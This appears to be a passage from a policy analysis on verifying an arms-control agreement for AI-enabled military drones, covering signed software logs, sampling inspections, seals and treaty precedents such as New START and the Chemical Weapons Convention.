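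From that moment, A may not move, open, update or restart the 20 drones. New START had a similar rule. Inspectors named the base within four hours of landing in the country. Within another hour, the host had to stop removing missiles, mobile launchers and any vehicle large enough to hide one, and could not start fitting or removing warheads. Once the inspectors had chosen particular launchers, the restrictions ended for all the others. A would likewise get the other 580 drones back as soon as the draw was over, so an air force could tolerate the freeze.

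Nobody can watch 20 drones at several bases at once, so the software freeze depends on the signing units. Each unit's counter and clock show whether its drone restarted after the draw. B should also refuse any software version that A deposited after B announced the visit.

Some of the drones will be away. The START I treaty of 1991 dealt with this problem for truck-mounted missiles. After an exercise in which the missiles left their bases, the other side could choose up to 40% of the bases involved for inspection, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A could promise to show a drawn drone on its return, before it flies again. Lost drones should be excused only if A reported the loss before the announcement.

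### Reading the log

For each drone, the check could go like this:

1. A's crew rolls the drone into a tent of metal fabric that blocks radio signals, and starts it on its own battery.
2. A technician connects the signing unit to a reader with a cable a metre long. Nothing else touches the drone's electronics.
3. B's inspector supplies a challenge, and the reader checks the log as the checking computer does for the planning system, using the public key in the opened deposit.

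The tent protects A by keeping the drone's emissions inside. It also stops A from leaving the registered signing unit and computer on a workbench and relaying the challenge to them by radio. B couldn't detect the relay by timing the answer, because a chip may take a millisecond to sign and relaying the challenge to the next hangar would add less than a thousandth of that.

A could supply the reader and B could test it, much as New START handled the satellite navigation receivers that confirmed inspectors were at the right silo. The host supplied two receivers, and both sides tested them at two known points, one chosen by the escort and the other by an inspector. The inspectors then sealed the receivers in a case, which the escort kept until the group reached the silo. B could test the reader on two spare signing units, one measuring the disclosed program and the other a copy with a single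 byte changed. A rigged reader might be built to detect the test, so B should also take the signed records home and check them again. Ninety days of hourly records from 20 drones come to 4.5 MB.

### The search

The inspectors then look for undeclared computers and radios. A's technicians remove the panels and trace the wires while B's inspectors compare what they see with the agreed wiring diagram. The inspectors carry little more than torches and tape measures. Under New START, inspectors could point at something suspicious and agree on the camera angle, but the host's escort took the picture with the host's camera, and both sides signed the prints. That rule would suit A because no memory card would leave the base.

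Weighing a system can also help reveal a hidden second computer, if the tolerance is small enough. New START accepted a missile whose measured length was within 3% of the declared figure. The same tolerance on the weight of a 20-kilogram drone would be 600 grams, more than enough for a small computer module. A hidden radio that only receives is even harder to detect, because it gives off almost no signal and inspectors have to find it by eye.

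A will want to cover some parts, such as a secret camera or a jammer. *Managed access* rules let a host hide anything unrelated to the agreement while still showing inspectors what they came to see. Under the verification annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit a sample's analysis to whether banned chemicals are present. The host can also let inspectors choose some rooms at random instead of seeing them all. A host that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance in another way.

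New START applied the idea to warheads. The inspectors first looked at the covers and confirmed that the room contained no other warheads. The host then fitted the covers over the warheads out of the inspectors' sight, and each inspector had 15 minutes to count the shapes from no more than five metres away. If the host said that one object on the missile was not nuclear, it could prove this with a neutron detector, which the escort held at a spot the inspectors chose. The object passed if its average count was no higher than *b* + 4√*b*, where *b* is the average background count, so with a background of 100 the limit was 140. The test showed that the object was not nuclear without revealing anything about the warheads beside it.

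Covers are riskier on a drone than in an inspection that counts shapes, because the inspectors are looking for a hidden computer and a cover could conceal one. A should therefore have to show that no wire runs from a covered part to anything that can release a weapon or change the signing unit's measurements. In the planning room, A can log off the screens, cover the neighbouring racks and lead inspectors along a screened path to the one machine they came to inspect.

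After the search, the inspectors seal the panels over the signing unit and its connections. B supplies the seals, and A can take a few at random to examine. A New START inspection team could bring 100 numbered seals. A will have to break some seals to make repairs, and if B leaves spares behind, A can open any drone and claim it was for maintenance. B can discourage this by drawing a separate sample of the repaired drones at the next visit.

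### The 2021 proposals from CSET

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, is one of the few attempts to design such inspections specifically for AI. Mittelsteadt proposes mechanisms for establishing whether an AI program can control a particular function of a drone, such as the use of force, and presents them as possibilities for engineers to develop.

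His most useful idea is to inspect only the parts that AI must not control. The host opens these parts, called *verification zones*, to inspectors. Everything else is a *quarantine zone*, which inspectors don't enter and assume contains AI. They then trace where the weapon gets its orders, and the drone fails the inspection if an order can come from a quarantine zone. A *checkpoint* between the zones could let through target coordinates from a navigation AI but block an order to fire. A's separate release computer would be such a checkpoint.

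The scheme has weaknesses for A's drones. Mittelsteadt would let hosts keep the operating system secret, but a secret operating system could subvert any checkpoint that runs under it, so the separation has to be physical. A checkpoint also doesn't help if the quarantined AI controls what the operator sees, because the operator would then give a real order based on whatever the AI presented. Mittelsteadt expects that many existing systems are too interconnected to divide this way.

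He also suggests looking for AI chips. If the weapon-release part contains none and isn't connected to a part that does, AI probably doesn't control it. In 2021 he cited a forecast that specialised chips would make up 70% of the chips in AI systems within five years, but he conceded that ordinary processors might be enough for small drones. A chip search is of limited use for A, whose drones openly carry an AI targeting model, because finding an AI chip on one wouldn't show a violation. It is still worth searching the release computer, which shouldn't contain an AI chip.

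The third proposal is to fingerprint the approved code after one inspection and check the code against that fingerprint at the next, or to fit a device that fingerprints the code at intervals and broadcasts the result. Comparing fingerprints is the basis of all attestation, but broadcasting them would bring back the dangers of a live link. Mittelsteadt argues that storing the fingerprint puts no secrets at risk, though the fingerprint of a short setting could reveal it. He mentions scrambled but working code as an alternative record, and cites DARPA as saying that the best such scrambling took about a day to undo. Scrambling would add nothing here, because B has already read A's program.

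### A listening device on the drone

Mittelsteadt's last and most intrusive proposal is to leave a sensor on the inspected system to monitor its radio emissions. Computers give off faint emissions, known as Van Eck radiation, that depend on what they are doing. In 1985, the Dutch researcher they are named after showed that he could use them to reconstruct the picture on a screen from outside the building. The sensor would record normal emission patterns during a training period, then report any pattern it hadn't recorded. Mittelsteadt cites DARPA-funded research that used nearly the same method to find malware more than 99% of the time.

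He concludes that such a sensor could detect violations beyond reasonable doubt, which goes further than the evidence. He gives no false alarm rate. If each sensor raised one false alarm every 1,000 hours, 600 drones running ten hours a week would produce six a week. He admits that ageing chips, power lines and jamming equipment change the emissions, and that nobody has studied the method properly on deep learning. The lack of research on deep learning may be decisive, because a retrained model of the same size runs the same instructions on different numbers, so a sensor that recognises instructions would probably miss the swap that B cares about most. A's weekly updates would also make the dictionary obsolete, and somebody would have to retrain the sensor inside A's bases.

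Mittelsteadt thinks the garbled signal protects the host because it shows that the code has changed without revealing the code, but he also says that intercepted emissions can reveal a system's functions and even the code it processes. A rival with months of recordings could learn when the planning system is on, how heavily it is used and whether the workload rises before an operation. The antenna might also pick up nearby screens or the signing unit's emissions, and enough of the latter can sometimes reveal a secret key, which would let B forge records against A. American operatives reportedly hid antennas in UNSCOM's relays, so A has good reason to refuse a rival's receiver in its headquarters. B would have little reason to believe a sensor that A owned. The seals and the signed log serve the same purpose and reveal far less.

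### How many drones to check

Mittelsteadt quotes a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense: a verifier should detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond to it. B therefore has to decide how many altered drones would matter. Let *N* be the number of drones in the fleet, *m* the number that A has altered and *n* the number that B draws. The chance that the draw contains at least one altered drone is

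1 − C(*N* − *m*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible draws that happen to contain only clean drones. The table applies the formula to 600 drones.

| Altered drones | Checks needed for 95% | Chance that 20 checks find one | Chance over four such rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 56 | 65% | 98% |
| 6 | 235 | 18% | 56% |
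| 1 | 570 | 3% | 13% |

B can't realistically rule out a single altered drone, because that would mean checking almost the whole fleet. If the number that matters is 30 altered drones, 20 checks a quarter are enough to give B confidence over a full year, though a violation that begins in January may well go unnoticed until summer. B has to include previously checked drones in each new draw. Otherwise A could load its undisclosed program onto the 20 that B had just cleared.

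These figures apply to reading the log, which is quick. Opening a drone and tracing its wires takes much longer. If 30 drones contain a hidden computer and inspectors search only four of the 20, they have a 19% chance of opening at least one of the 30 in each round, and a 56% chance over a year.

The formula also assumes that B draws from the whole fleet. If B instead picks one base at random each quarter and checks only the drones there, A can put all 30 altered drones at one base. B then has a 10% chance of visiting that base each quarter, or 34% over a year. Drawing across all ten bases means that either B needs several teams or A has to bring the drones to one place. Moving the drones does little harm to the log check, because the signing unit records what happens on the way, but it makes the search unreliable, because A could remove a hidden computer before the drone arrives. B should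 therefore search drones where it finds them, even if it reads their logs at a central depot.

### What advance notice does to these figures

New START required 32 hours' notice before inspectors landed. The inspectors then had up to four hours to name the base, and the host had one hour to impose the freeze, so the host could have as long as 37 hours. At ten minutes a drone, one technician could reload 222 drones in that time. If B checked only the software installed on the day of the inspection, one technician could clean all 30 of A's drones in five hours, and B would have no chance of catching it however many drones it checked. Even with one hour's notice, two technicians could clean 12 of them, cutting B's chance from 65% to 46%.

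The log changes this, because B is then sampling everything the drone has run since the last visit. A can then only destroy the evidence, for example by crashing the drone or damaging its signing unit. If A did this to 24 of the 30, B's chance of drawing one of the other six would be only 18%, but 24 accidents in 37 hours would be worse for A than a failed check. Seals do the same for hardware. If they are good, A has time to remove a hidden computer but not to hide that it opened the case.

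The longer the traces last, the more notice B can give before an inspection, so B should bargain harder over the signing unit and the log than over a few hours of warning.

### Quotas, notice and equipment in earlier treaties

Three agreements show what hosts have accepted. The Chemical Weapons Convention figures are for a challenge inspection, which any member can request at any site in another member's territory.

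| | INF Treaty | New START | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits allowed | 20 a year for three years, then 15 for five years, then 10 for five years | 18 a year | No fixed number |
| Notice before arrival in the country | 16 hours | 32 hours | 12 hours |
| Site named | 4 to 24 hours after arrival | Within 4 hours of arrival | In the notice |
| Time to bring inspectors to the site | 9 hours | 24 hours | Up to 36 hours |
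| Instruments | Inspectors brought them and the host examined them | Split between the two sides | Inspectors bring them from an approved list |

The INF Treaty also let each side keep up to 30 inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The Soviet factory was at Votkinsk. This method works for objects that have to pass through a gate, but software can reach a system without passing through one.

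New START allowed 18 visits, ten to bases with deployed weapons and eight to places with only non-deployed ones. START I had allowed 28, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that each of the ten visits did work that had previously taken two, because inspectors checked the declared data and counted warheads on the same trip. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes a claim by Admiral Mullen, then the top US military officer, that there were almost twice as many inspections per facility as before. Eighteen visits to 35 Russian sites, against 28 to 70 under START I, is an increase of only 29% per site. The claim holds if each of the ten combined visits counts as two, which brings the total to 28.

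Under New START, the United States and Russia each used all 18 of their inspections in the first treaty year. By October of the second year, the United States had used 14 and Russia 12, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*.

On each of the ten visits, inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. Suppose a side had 700 deployed missiles, the treaty's limit for missiles and bombers together, and had put extra warheads on 30 of them. Ten random choices would find at least one of the 30 about 36% of the time. The governments accepted this because they had satellites and could use intelligence to decide which missile to check. B has much less of this help with drones, so it needs more than ten checks a year.

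The chemical convention limits yearly inspections of a country's ordinary chemical plants to three plus 5% of its declared sites, or 20 if that is lower. The same rule would allow 20 checks a year on a fleet of 600 drones, and those checks would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of 30 altered drones. A percentage quota suits the host's budget, but the number of checks B needs depends mainly on how many altered drones it wants to catch. The challenge inspection is the convention's strongest tool, but no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. The host may also keep the team outside the perimeter for up to 108 hours after it lands. Chemicals leave residues that survive such a delay, but a drone's earlier software leaves no trace unless a log recorded it.

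### When the visits stop

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) compares how intensive verification rules are across 31 arms control agreements in an Uppsala University database. Its score, from 0 to 100, combines the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access (each weighted 2), whether inspections happen automatically and how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover (each weighted 1.5), the independence of inspectors, and provisions for satellites and similar national means. START I scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84, the INF Treaty at 53.74 and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal at 48.82. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no negotiated verification system, scored 18.82.

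Wan and colleagues produced the comparison in a two-day research event and chose the weights themselves, so small differences mean little. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with many exceptions. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, meaning that both sides wanted strict checks and could demand them of each other. This is an argument for a mutual arrangement between A and B, in which A's inspectors also draw numbers from B's fleet.

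The score measures what a treaty provides for, which can differ greatly from what happens. None of the four top-scoring treaties is still in operation. New START had one of the strongest inspection systems ever written, but it went without inspections for almost six years before it expired. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, not because of cheating. They never resumed, although the two governments extended the treaty in February 2021. In August 2022 Russia closed its sites to inspection, complaining that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. It suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired three years later.

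A signing unit would have kept recording throughout. But it would have spent six years in A's hands, long enough for a state laboratory to try to extract its key, and B would have had no recent seal to rely on. Monthly deposits need no inspector and would stop A from rewriting old records after extracting the key. A and B should therefore agree that deposits continue when visits are suspended.

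## Judging the results: one arrangement worked through with numbers

Deposits, logs and inspections are worth their cost only if together they would catch something. To estimate how much, suppose that A has 600 reusable drones at 12 bases, 3,000 expendable munitions and one air-gapped planning system. The figures below rest on these invented assumptions:

- Every drone and the planning system has a signing unit with its own battery. The unit fingerprints the software at each start and at random moments averaging one an hour, and keeps a year of records.
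- A hands over one deposit a month, covering all the records and maintenance reports. It also deposits each new software version before installing it.
- B's inspectors come every 90 days with 32 hours' notice. They draw 20 drones at random from the whole fleet, read their logs and search four of them for a hidden computer. A search finds a hidden computer half the time.
- The inspectors also check 100 munitions, each of which has its own sealed crate. They read the planning system's whole log and take a copy home on a disk.
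- In any 90 days, 2% of the drones develop an innocent mismatch, such as missing records after a crash.
- A has not extracted a signing key or learned to open a seal without leaving a mark. If it has, the figures that depend on logs or seals no longer hold.

### A lasting change, a crisis and a hidden system

Suppose A loads 30 drones with a program that skips the operator's approval, and leaves it there. By the sampling formula, B has a 65% chance of drawing at least one of these drones at the next visit, and an 88% chance by the visit after that. If A makes the change on a random day, B finds it after 94 days on average. Restoring the disclosed program before a visit doesn't hide the change, because the logs still contain it.

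Munitions keep no log while they are switched off. If A alters 90 of them, one technician can restore all 90 in 15 hours, well within the notice period, and the software check will find nothing wrong. But the broken seals will remain, and B's sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of the opened crates.

In a crisis, A could convert the whole fleet in one night, because five technicians at each base, taking ten minutes per drone, need only 100 minutes. Even if they restore the disclosed program three days later, all 600 logs will contain the change, so B is certain to see it at the next visit, on average 45 days after the conversion. If A converts only the 50 drones at one base, B has an 83% chance of detecting the change at that visit.

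The planning system is easier to misuse briefly. If A swaps the program for half an hour without restarting the computer, there is a 39% chance that a measurement catches the swap. If A does this every night for a week, the chance of being caught at least once rises to 97%.

A crisis may also delay the visit. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) left Syria on 17 March 2026 because of the security situation and returned only after it improved, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). IAEA (2025) reported that its verification of Iran's declared highly enriched uranium was overdue.

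An undeclared second system is the hardest breach to find. If A hides an extra computer in 30 of its declared drones, their logs will show nothing wrong, and only the search can reveal it. B has about a 10% chance of finding one per visit. If A instead keeps 50 unregistered drones in a warehouse, or runs a second planning system in another building, nothing in the arrangement would detect them.

Syria's chemical weapons programme is a warning about undeclared sites. The OPCW believes that more than 100 locations Syria did not declare may have been part of the programme. In May 2026, its inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions at such locations. They had been checking Syria's declaration for 12 years, but they reached these locations only after the government changed and the new authorities helped them.

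| Breach | What would catch it | Chance at the next visit | Chance within four visits | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 drones altered until found | Logs of the drawn drones | 65% | 98% | 94 days |
| All 600 drones altered for three days | Any drone's log | 100% | 100% | 45 days |
| 50 drones at one base altered for three days | Logs of the drawn drones | 83% | Over 99% | 63 days |
| Planning system altered for half an hour, once | A measurement that happens to fall in that half hour | 39% | 39% | 45 days, if at all |
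| Munitions altered and fired between visits | Nothing, though a console record may be missing | 0% | 0% | Never |
| Hidden computer in 30 declared drones | The search | 10% | 33% | Over two years |
| Unregistered drones or a second planning system | Nothing except intelligence or a whistleblower | 0% | 0% | Never |

### Evidence that arrives after the event

The delays matter more than the percentages, because B can't use evidence it reads every 90 days to detect a change A made last night.

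*Timely inspection and deterrence* uses *critical time* to mean the longest delay within which an inspector must detect a violation for the agreement to serve its purpose. The IAEA estimates in its safeguards glossary that a state would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into finished weapon components, one to three months if it started with irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months if it started with low-enriched uranium. The agency uses the time available for detection to plan how often it checks. For A's drones, the critical time is 100 minutes, and the interval between visits is about 1,300 times as long.

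More frequent visits can't close a gap of that size. Baker and colleagues estimate that the cost of most checks rises roughly in proportion to their speed, so daily visits would cost about 90 times as much as quarterly ones and would still come too late. They add that extra speed loses its value once political deliberation takes longer than detection. Daley similarly says that monitoring provides "information, not a warning" if it discovers a banned AI training run only after the developer has copied the finished model.

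Late information can still deter A from a lasting breach. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, model a nuclear plant whose operator gains more the longer a violation stays hidden. Inspectors come twice without warning during a period of length *T*, and each visit misses an existing violation with probability *β*. A complete stocktaking at the end misses nothing. Leaving false alarms aside, the operator of a plant where cheating pays can expect its violation to stay hidden for an average of

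*T* / (3 − 2*β*).

If B inspected in this way and each surprise visit missed 30 altered drones 35% of the time, A could fly the undisclosed program undetected for an average of 159 days over a year. A would stay honest if the penalty for being caught outweighed the gain from those 159 days.

That calculation doesn't cover a surprise attack, because A may no longer care about the penalty by the time B finds the evidence. The model also includes a final check that can't fail, which B could get only by reading all 600 logs.

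### Mismatches that mean nothing

If 2% of the drones (12) have an innocent mismatch, a sample of 20 has a 34% chance of including at least one of them. Over four visits the chance rises to 81%, so an honest A should expect to have to explain a mismatch in most years.

A mismatch can take several forms, and some are much easier to explain than others:

- Records are missing because a battery ran down or a crash damaged the unit.
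- The log contains a fingerprint that A deposited but B hasn't yet seen opened. This is what an urgent patch should look like if A followed the rules.
- The log contains an old version that B knows. A crew probably missed an update.
- The log contains a fingerprint that matches no deposit. Either a file is damaged or A ran a program it never disclosed.

Whenever a fingerprint matches no deposit, A should keep a copy of the software so that B can compare it with the disclosed program. A damaged file would differ from that program in a few places, while a different program would differ throughout. If A has already wiped the drone, B can't tell a damaged file from a violation.

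Missing records are harder to judge. Suppose B's analysts thought before the visit that there was a 5% chance that A had altered 30 drones and was passing them off as failures. A sample would contain at least one mismatch 34% of the time if A is honest and 77% of the time if it isn't, so finding one or more should raise the analysts' estimate only to about 11%. Two or more would appear 6% of the time if A is honest and 42% of the time if it isn't, which would raise the estimate to about 28%.

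So B could ask questions about a single mismatch and demand a further sample if there are two. An honest A would face that demand about once every four years. If 30 of A's drones were altered, the chance of A facing it within four visits would be 88%.

### From a question to a special visit

Before any of this happens, A and B have to agree on what counts as a breach. Even after decades of nuclear inspections, there are no accepted definitions of diversion and non-compliance, according to VCDNP (2022), a Vienna research centre. A and B also need a name for cases that aren't yet breaches. The IAEA uses *anomaly* for an unusual condition that might result from diversion, and for anything that stops the agency from reaching a conclusion, such as refused access or signs of tampering with its equipment. If A and B adopted that definition, A's refusal to answer a question would count as an anomaly,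 and the question would stay open.

Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous findings in order of severity, from asking for clarification to making the host switch off its AI computing clusters. To see how this could work for A's drones, suppose drone 214 has no records from 22:00 on 2 June to 07:00 on 3 June.

1. **Questions.** A has five days to explain. It says that the signing unit's battery failed. A permanent commission of experts from both sides handles the question, so that it doesn't begin as a dispute between governments. Baker and colleagues note that studies of arms control have found such commissions helpful.
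2. **Deposited records.** A opens the maintenance report for 3 June, which was part of the June deposit. If B drew the drone in July, A wrote the report before it knew that anyone would ask. B also picks ten other drones at the same base, and A opens their records for that night. If several of them stopped at 22:00 too, a single bad battery isn't the reason.
3. **A repeat check.** Inspectors test the unit and its battery, then draw 60 more drones. If A has altered 30 drones in the fleet, this sample has a 96% chance of including at least one.
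4. **A special visit.** Inspectors come to the base at a few hours' notice and search drone 214, its neighbours and the workshop. A may have to let them see things that it could cover on an ordinary visit.

Each step burdens A more than the one before, so A has a reason to keep good maintenance records. Baker and colleagues would also allow a precautionary pause in extreme cases. Here a pause would mean grounding the whole fleet, which A will refuse if B might be planning an attack. Grounding only the drones under suspicion is more realistic.

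Other verification designs also follow a simple check with a closer one. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) simulates inspector satellites that look for nuclear warheads hidden in a large constellation. It sets the false alarm rate at one in 1,000, so at most about ten satellites need a second inspection from closer range. B can't set its rate this way, because its false alarms come from flat batteries and crashes rather than from a threshold it can adjust.

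Avenhaus and Krieger conclude that planners can ignore false alarms because they barely change the best inspection times. In their model, however, a false alarm can't happen once the operator has begun cheating, so an inspector who finds that an alarm was false knows that the plant was clean. B learns much less by confirming that drone 214 really had a flat battery, because that isn't evidence about the other 599 drones.

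### Excuses that add up

A can exploit the 2%. If B expects 12 failures a quarter and the true number is six, A can disconnect the signing units of six more drones, train with undisclosed software for a night and report six flat batteries. Each excuse would be believable, and A could support it with a maintenance report it wrote at the time.

A therefore benefits if B believes the units fail often, so B shouldn't take the failure rate from A. B could measure the rate itself by running the same units in its own drones, or in a laboratory, for a year before the arrangement begins.

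B also needs a register of every gap it has seen, including those it accepted. In four visits, B reads 80 logs and should find one or two innocent mismatches. If it sets the limit at five, an honest A crosses it in about 2% of years. An A that passes off 30 altered drones as failures every quarter crosses it in about two-thirds of years. With only six altered drones a quarter, A would probably stay under the limit, so B also has to look at the pattern:

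- **Timing.** If failures are independent, the chance that three particular ones fall on the same night of a 90-day period is 1 in 8,100. A very cold night could cause a real cluster, but B can look up the weather.
- **Exercises.** Gaps that keep coming just before or during A's exercises are suspicious even if each has a good explanation.
- **Length.** Flat batteries should leave gaps of very different lengths. If most gaps last one night, somebody may be reconnecting the units in the morning.
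- **Place.** If one base has most of the failures, B should draw more drones there.

Inspectors have had to judge such patterns before. On 21 January 2023, IAEA inspectors discovered that Iran had connected centrifuges at its Fordow plant in a way "substantially different" from its declaration. Samples they took the next day contained uranium particles enriched to as much as 83.7%, although Iran had been enriching to 60%. Iran blamed "unintended fluctuations", according to WISH-TV's *UN report*. The agency increased the frequency and intensity of its checks at the plant before the dispute was settled, according to a report quoted by Crisis Group. About four months after the discovery, it found Iran's information "not inconsistent" with the explanation and had no further questions "at this stage" (quoted in The National's *Iran has resolved two inquiries from inspectors, IAEA report says*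 (2023)).

In the same 2023 report, the agency closed its inquiry into traces of man-made uranium at another site, Marivan, according to AP. Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025) reported that two years later the agency concluded that three locations had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that ran until the early 2000s. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, reads the agency's report as naming Marivan among the three. Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution* lists Turquzabad instead. If the Institute is right, a site whose file the agency had closed was part of a real breach. Iran International also reports that the agency found that Iran had repeatedly "sanitized locations" and given inaccurate explanations over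 the years.

Syria's explanations came as corrections to its original declaration, which it had amended 20 times by October 2024, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR). The OPCW has resolved seven of the 26 questions that inspectors have raised since 2014. A state that keeps adding things it left out of its declaration is probably still hiding something, even though each amendment could look like progress.

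B should therefore close a question with "no further questions" rather than "innocent", and keep the evidence. Monthly deposits let B reopen a case years later, provided A has to keep the records behind them. If B confirms a breach, checking 20 random drones is no longer enough. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes arms control as a field in which an identified violator comes under much tighter surveillance.

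### Changing one setting at a time

The table varies one setting at a time. The drone figures assume that A has altered 30 drones, and the planning system figures assume a single half-hour session. The figures for exposure from signatures assume that a rigged unit hides 10 bits in each signature, as in the earlier calculation of what could leak.

| Setting | Chance of detection | Average delay | What A exposes |
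|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point:** 20 drones every 90 days | 65% per visit | 94 days | 80 drone logs a year; an innocent mismatch at 34% of visits |
| 10 drones per visit | 40% per visit | 178 days | 40 logs a year; an innocent mismatch at 18% of visits |
| 60 drones per visit | 96% per visit | 49 days | 240 logs a year; an innocent mismatch at 72% of visits |
| Visits every 30 days | 65% per visit | 31 days | 240 logs a year; inspectors on A's bases every month |
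| Visits every 180 days | 65% per visit | 188 days | 40 logs a year; inspectors only twice a year |
| **Starting point:** 2,160 planning-system signatures per quarter | 39% per session | 45 days | Up to 675 hidden locations |
| 100 signatures, which B picks at random | 2% per session | 45 days | Up to 31 hidden locations |
| 12,960 signatures, one every ten minutes | 95% per session | 45 days | Up to 4,050 hidden locations |

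Inspectors open 240 logs a year whether they check 60 drones every quarter or 20 every month, but monthly checks find the change 18 days sooner on average. Even a perfect quarterly check has an average delay of 45 days. Monthly checks also produce fewer innocent mismatches at a time, so A has less to explain at each visit, but foreign inspectors arrive three times as often and see more of A's bases. If A can tolerate the visitors, small and frequent checks are the better choice.

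The number of signatures is different, because B can benefit from them without taking them home. The planning system could measure itself every ten minutes while a computer in the inspection room checks all 12,960 records and releases only a yes or no. B would keep the 95% chance, and the signatures would leak nothing, but B couldn't re-examine the records later. Opening 100 records at random is a poor compromise because it would almost never catch a short session.

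The drone logs can leak more than the planning system does. Twenty drones produce 43,200 signatures in 90 days, enough to secretly encode up to 13,500 locations, such as places the drones have been. Signatures with only one valid form are therefore even more useful on the drones than at headquarters.

For the planning system alone, A could cut the delay from weeks to about an hour by sending the records through a one-way link. B would then see a lasting change almost at once, though it would still miss a half-hour session 61% of the time. B would also notice whenever the reports stopped.
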